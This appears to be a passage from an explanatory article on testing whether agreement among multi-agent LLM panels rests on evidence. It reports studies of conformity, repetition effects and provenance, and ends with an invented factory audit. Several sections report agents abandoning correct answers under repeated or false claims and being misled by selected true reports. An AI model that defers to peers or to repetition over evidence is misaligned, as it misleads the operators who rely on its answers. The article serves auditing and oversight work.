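Trained programs can learn that two models tend to be wrong together, or that one model is confident for no good reason. But what they learn may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Kallem also warns that these programs need retraining whenever a model on the panel changes, and may amplify biases that all the models share.

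### When every model agrees

All these methods need some disagreement among the models to change the result. If every model gives the same answer, any set of positive weights selects it, and so does a vote by families. An auditor may still find different reasoning, but every branch leads to that answer, and a learned program has no other answer to choose.

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. Turkmen and colleagues consider an unlimited number of models, each with accuracy $\alpha$, whose errors partly depend on a shared random factor. Even the best possible rule is wrong with probability

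$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation that the shared factor creates between the models' underlying tendencies to err. At an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.55, about the average in their medical test, the error rate never falls below 13%.

An operator can still use past results to judge how far to trust a unanimous answer. Kohli's panel was wrong on about 9% of its unanimous items, so an operator could reasonably put about 91% confidence in its next unanimous answer to a similar question. But no voting rule can identify which unanimous answers are wrong without an external check.

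## How can one test whether a consensus rests on evidence?

Operators can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the answer is right, but they can find out how the agents came to agree. Most of the five tests below hold the evidence fixed and change something else.

| Test | Hold fixed | Change | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after contact | Models, question, number of turns | Whether agents see one another's messages | How many agents move, and how often they all agree on a wrong answer | Agents also change their answers when alone |
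| Cause of a change | Starting answer | Whether agents see nothing, answers, or answers and reasons | Changes in each condition, and how many are right | The wording of the request to answer again |
| Timing of a change | Messages the agent has read | How much reasoning it has written | Whether it has already reached its final answer | A good argument can also persuade at once |
| Irrelevant features | The claim and the evidence | Copies, order, length, speaker labels | Whether the answer moves | Labels that carry real information |
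| Sources | The agents' reports | Whether the operator counts agents or sources | Separate sources behind each answer | Documents with a hidden common origin |

### Answers before and after contact

The simplest test is to save each agent's answer before any discussion and compare it with the final one. If a panel moves from a 6–4 split to a 9–1 split, three agents have changed their answers, and the operator can ask what new evidence they received.

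Some answers might have changed anyway, so the test needs a control in which the same agents answer the same number of times without seeing one another's messages. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used this control.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also used it, testing three small open models in groups of three copies of the same model. When the copies disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 94% to 99% of groups unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies worked alone. After debate, the three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without it.

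Accuracy changed much less than agreement. After three rounds, debate was more accurate than the initial vote by 1.2 points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than when they worked alone. When a 2 to 1 split became unanimous, the group chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so the first vote predicted most of these agreements.

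An operator can use the control to decide how much confidence to place in an agreement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* by comparing a panel that has communicated with a matched version that has not. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to votes that change when other agents' messages are hidden.

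### Why an answer changed

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of a changed answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Complete records were available for 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 pairs of one copy and one question.

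Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time. Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. Without the first condition, other agents would seem to have caused nearly half of the answers to change.

The table assigns each change to the simplest condition that produced it. For example, the second row covers agents that kept their answer when alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it.

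| When the agent changed | Number | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
| After seeing answers | 960 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Only after seeing reasons | 487 | 30.0% | 34.1% | 35.9% |

Most changes in every row led to a wrong answer, partly because many agents had no right answer to adopt. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's original answer. With that adjustment, agents that saw only answers adopted an available right answer 33% of the time and abandoned their own right answer 24% of the time.

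Discussion improved the majority vote no more than reconsidering alone did. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after the models either reconsidered alone or held a full discussion. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 majority votes, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

The solo baseline depends on the instructions and the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed 48% after seeing other agents' answers, so subtracting its solo rate would give a negative estimate of influence.

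Running the solo condition only once can also exaggerate influence. An agent whose answers vary at random may keep its answer in one run and change it in the next. Because the other agents are copies, its new answer will often match one that they gave. Some of the 960 changes in the second row may be due to chance, and repeating the solo condition several times would show how many.

### When an answer changed

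An agent may settle on a new answer before it writes its reasons for changing. To test this, Batra and colleagues took cases in which an agent had changed its answer, removed its written reasoning, and made it choose an answer right after reading the other agents' messages. They then checked whether this choice matched the answer it had changed to. As a control, they used agents that had changed their answers without seeing any messages.

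| Model | Already at the new answer, after reading messages | Already at the new answer, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, it would already have given the new answer before writing any reasons. Careful reasoning in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced the agreement.

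Batra and colleagues also replaced Qwen's reasoning with other text. With neutral filler, the gap between debate and solo work stayed about the same. With reasoning about a different question, the gap shrank to 4.6 points, but this second control is hard to interpret because the change came mostly from a rise in the solo figure to 48.0%.

An agent that changed its answer early may have been responding to the arguments in the messages rather than copying an answer. To separate these effects, Batra and colleagues showed agents only the final answer from each message, or only the argument. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the other agent's answer relative to Qwen's own by about 1.8. The argument alone multiplied them by 3.7, and the full message by 7.0. Arguments also affected Gemma more than bare answers did.

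This comparison probably overstates how much argument quality matters, since an argument is longer than a bare answer and often reveals its conclusion. Bad arguments can also persuade models. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from another agent. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. A better test compares right and wrong arguments of the same length, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did.

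### Copies, order, length and speaker labels

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether models respond to the speaker or only to the claim. They took questions that six small open models had answered correctly and inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer. With no speaker named, the models gave up 66.5% of their right answers. They gave up 57.4% when each line came from a numbered person and 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of expert professors. Asking the models to double-check, without suggesting an answer, changed only 10.3%.

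Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated claim, so calling it peer pressure would be misleading. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line can be more persuasive than having different speakers each say it once. The wrong answer should be plausible, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models more readily adopt errors they already consider likely.

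*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how repeating a report affects whether models accept false claims. It used news reports about invented people, so the models could not already know the facts. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims with one report and 71% with three identical reports, while phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. With ten copies, the rates were 44% and 50%. An audit should therefore try several numbers of copies, since comparing only one with ten would miss much of the effect.

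Metales and colleagues also told the models that all the copies came from one source. With this note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76% with three copies. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes a simple test for the effects of length and tone. An agent receives the same number in a plain, confident, hesitant or wordy message, and a control receives no message. Shuffling the messages can test the effect of order. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the other agents' answers on the science questions, the share of otherwise stable agents that switched to a peer's answer fell only from 29% to 27%.

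Speaker labels need more care because some, such as a true track record, are evidence. Only a false or irrelevant label reveals unearned influence. In Batra and colleagues' tests, presenting another agent's message as the model's own earlier answer multiplied by 2.1 to 3.7 the odds that the model would give the message's answer, although the text was identical. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A stated track record influenced all three models more than the title of professor did.

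### One document, one witness

If five agents read the same document, they are closer to one witness than to five. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows why an operator can't detect this from the reports alone. In one example, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two agents that are each right 70% of the time both report yes. The probability of yes is 70% if one copies the other and about 84.5% if they are independent, but the operator sees the same two reports in either case.

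The system therefore has to record where each claim came from. *When Truth Is Distributed* traced whether an agent cited a piece of evidence directly or took it from an earlier message. With such records, an operator can follow each claim back and count the original sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, finds that existing systems often record sources and tool calls but do little to connect these records across agents.

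Looking for similar text is a poor way to test whether a consensus rests on evidence. Metales and colleagues' software for finding near-copies detected 92% of lightly edited news reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded.

Ignoring shared sources can make a panel far too confident. Bara had a small language model repeatedly estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. The resulting 95% ranges contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo.

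A second reader can still add something by catching the first reader's mistakes. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the document's own error, $\nu^2$ the variance of each reader's error, and $\gamma$ the correlation between readers' errors. The average of $m$ readers then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2+\nu^2\left(\gamma+\frac{1-\gamma}{m}\right)$$

Only the last part shrinks as more agents read the document. With Bara's estimates for the memos, even an unlimited number of readers would count as only about 1.2 independent reports.

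Counting each source once discards evidence when reports from the same source make errors that are at least partly independent. In a set of artificial problems in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), three agreeing reports from one source were worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how closely their errors were linked. When the errors were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 to count each source once made its probabilities less accurate. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when several papers describe one clinical trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to medical reviews, recommends linking such papers while keeping the useful information from each, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026).

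An operator can also change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. In *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), an experiment by the developer Grainulation, five small models answered questions and cited passages. Another model checked whether the passages supported the answers, and a fixed rule used these checks to correct the vote. The rule corrected 91 wrong votes, but 76 of those corrections disappeared when Grainulation removed the passages or replaced them with unrelated text. Most of the corrections therefore depended on the content of the passages.

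Even well-documented sources can give a false picture. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* found in November 2026 that a selection of true reports misled several agents, and that neither voting nor a judge reliably corrected the error.

### An invented audit

In a hypothetical case, ten agents discuss whether a factory will reopen by March 1, and nine end up saying yes. The operator then runs the tests.

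| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 9 yes, 1 no |
| Answers before contact | 6 yes, 4 no |
| The three agents that switched | One also switches when alone, and two switch after seeing only the others' answers. None has a source. |
| Sources behind the original six | Five agents read news stories based on one company press release, and one read a supplier's delivery record. |
| Rerun with one press-release agent instead of five | The two agents that had followed the others stay at no. |
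| Source behind the remaining no | An inspector's notice about unfinished repairs |

The nine yes votes rest on two sources, the press release and the delivery record. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the ten answers were independent and each right 70% of the time, the odds of reopening would be about 880 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the same were true of the three sources instead, with two pointing to yes and one to no, the probability would be 70%.

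That figure still depends on how reliable the sources are. If press releases like this one are right only 55% of the time, the probability falls to 55%. The supplier may also have scheduled its delivery because of the press release, and then the two sources supporting "yes" would not be fully independent. Provenance records can show that one agent used another's report, but they can't rule out every hidden connection between two documents.

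### Errors that every model shares

A panel could pass all these tests and still be wrong, because holding the evidence fixed can't reveal a mistake that every agent shares.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this limit. If the agents' answers are connected to the truth only through one shared way of representing the question, the answers would look the same whether that representation was accurate or misleading. No statistic based on those answers could then tell a right consensus from a wrong one.

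Finding such errors requires an external check, like asking the inspector whether the factory has passed or waiting until March 1. When a panel makes many decisions, the operator can check a random sample. The sample should include items that the panel rejected. It should also include unanimous decisions, because a shared error may cause no disagreement.

In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. This shows that 60% of the selected papers were good, but not how many good papers the reviewers missed. They could have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good ones. If experts judged 192 randomly chosen papers from the 800 rejected ones, the operator could estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample size depends on the precision the operator wants, not on the number of reviewers.
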